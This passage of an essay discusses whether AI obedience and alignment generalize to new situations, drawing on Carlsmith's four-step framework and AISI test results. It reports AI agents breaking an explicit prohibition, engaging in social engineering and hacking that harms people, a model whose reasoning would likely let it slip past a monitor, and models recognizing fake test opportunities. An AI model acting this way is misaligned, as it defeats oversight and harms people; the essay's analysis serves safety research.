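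The AISI results suggest that developers haven't completed the first step for long tasks. Even the explicit prohibition failed in 12% of samples, and such failures add up over many decisions. Carlsmith stresses that developers must judge behaviour accurately before they can correct it, and motivated reasoning makes this harder. In a separate incident at Anthropic, Järviniemi and colleagues report, a monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

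For the second step, Carlsmith discusses giving an AI a fake opportunity to go rogue and seeing whether the AI takes it. The AISI simulations work in roughly this way. Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on the method, because a sufficiently capable AI will recognize the fake and wait for a real opportunity. The exclusion of GPT-6 Astra supports the worry that an AI will recognize the fake. It isn't evidence that the AI will wait for a real opportunity, since a model can notice a simulation without planning to behave differently outside it.

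The third step is closest to the ordinary problem of novel directives. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do almost any task better by pressing a button for more computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, but never in conversations with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can predict how it will behave with those fans by also leaving fans of several other teams out of training and testing the AI on them first. If it never presses the button in those tests, there is no special reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans.

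Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a test of this type when they removed all health and science conversations from the special training data and still found gains on health evaluations. In the midtraining study, however, good results on nearby tests disappeared on more distant ones. Carlsmith acknowledges the limits of the football example, because a real chance to seize power may differ from every safe test in ways that matter, whereas one team's fans are much like another's. He therefore recommends testing a more capable AI thoroughly while its options are still limited, so that new abilities and new opportunities don't arrive together.

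Carlsmith is optimistic about the fourth step because sabotage or an attempted takeover would violate almost any reasonable set of instructions. AISI's testers made a similar assumption about social engineering and left out the rule against it. They could add the rule afterwards, but a developer can't do that after a failure on a dangerous input. To address this, Carlsmith suggests that AI systems that have passed the first three steps could help search the instructions for gaps.

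The alignment researcher Seth Herd also favors instruction-following as a target. He argues that it is easier to achieve than a full understanding of human values, partly because people can correct an obedient system as they go. The prohibition in the AISI follow-up was a correction of this kind, and it worked in 22 of 25 samples. But people have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and AISI detected the agents' activity on 28 July, after it had begun on 25 July. Herd also warns that obedient systems could be dangerous when used by people with bad aims. Training on beneficial traits reduced that danger in the persona tests, but only by making the model less obedient.

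Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more optimistic. He argues that alignment should generalize further than capabilities because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and because ordinary text is full of human judgements to learn from. The gains from health conversations fit this argument, as do the answers Mythos 5 gave when AISI questioned it. But the model's actions don't fit, because its hacking skills carried over to the unfamiliar situation better than its restraint did, even though it could tell that the attack would hurt someone.
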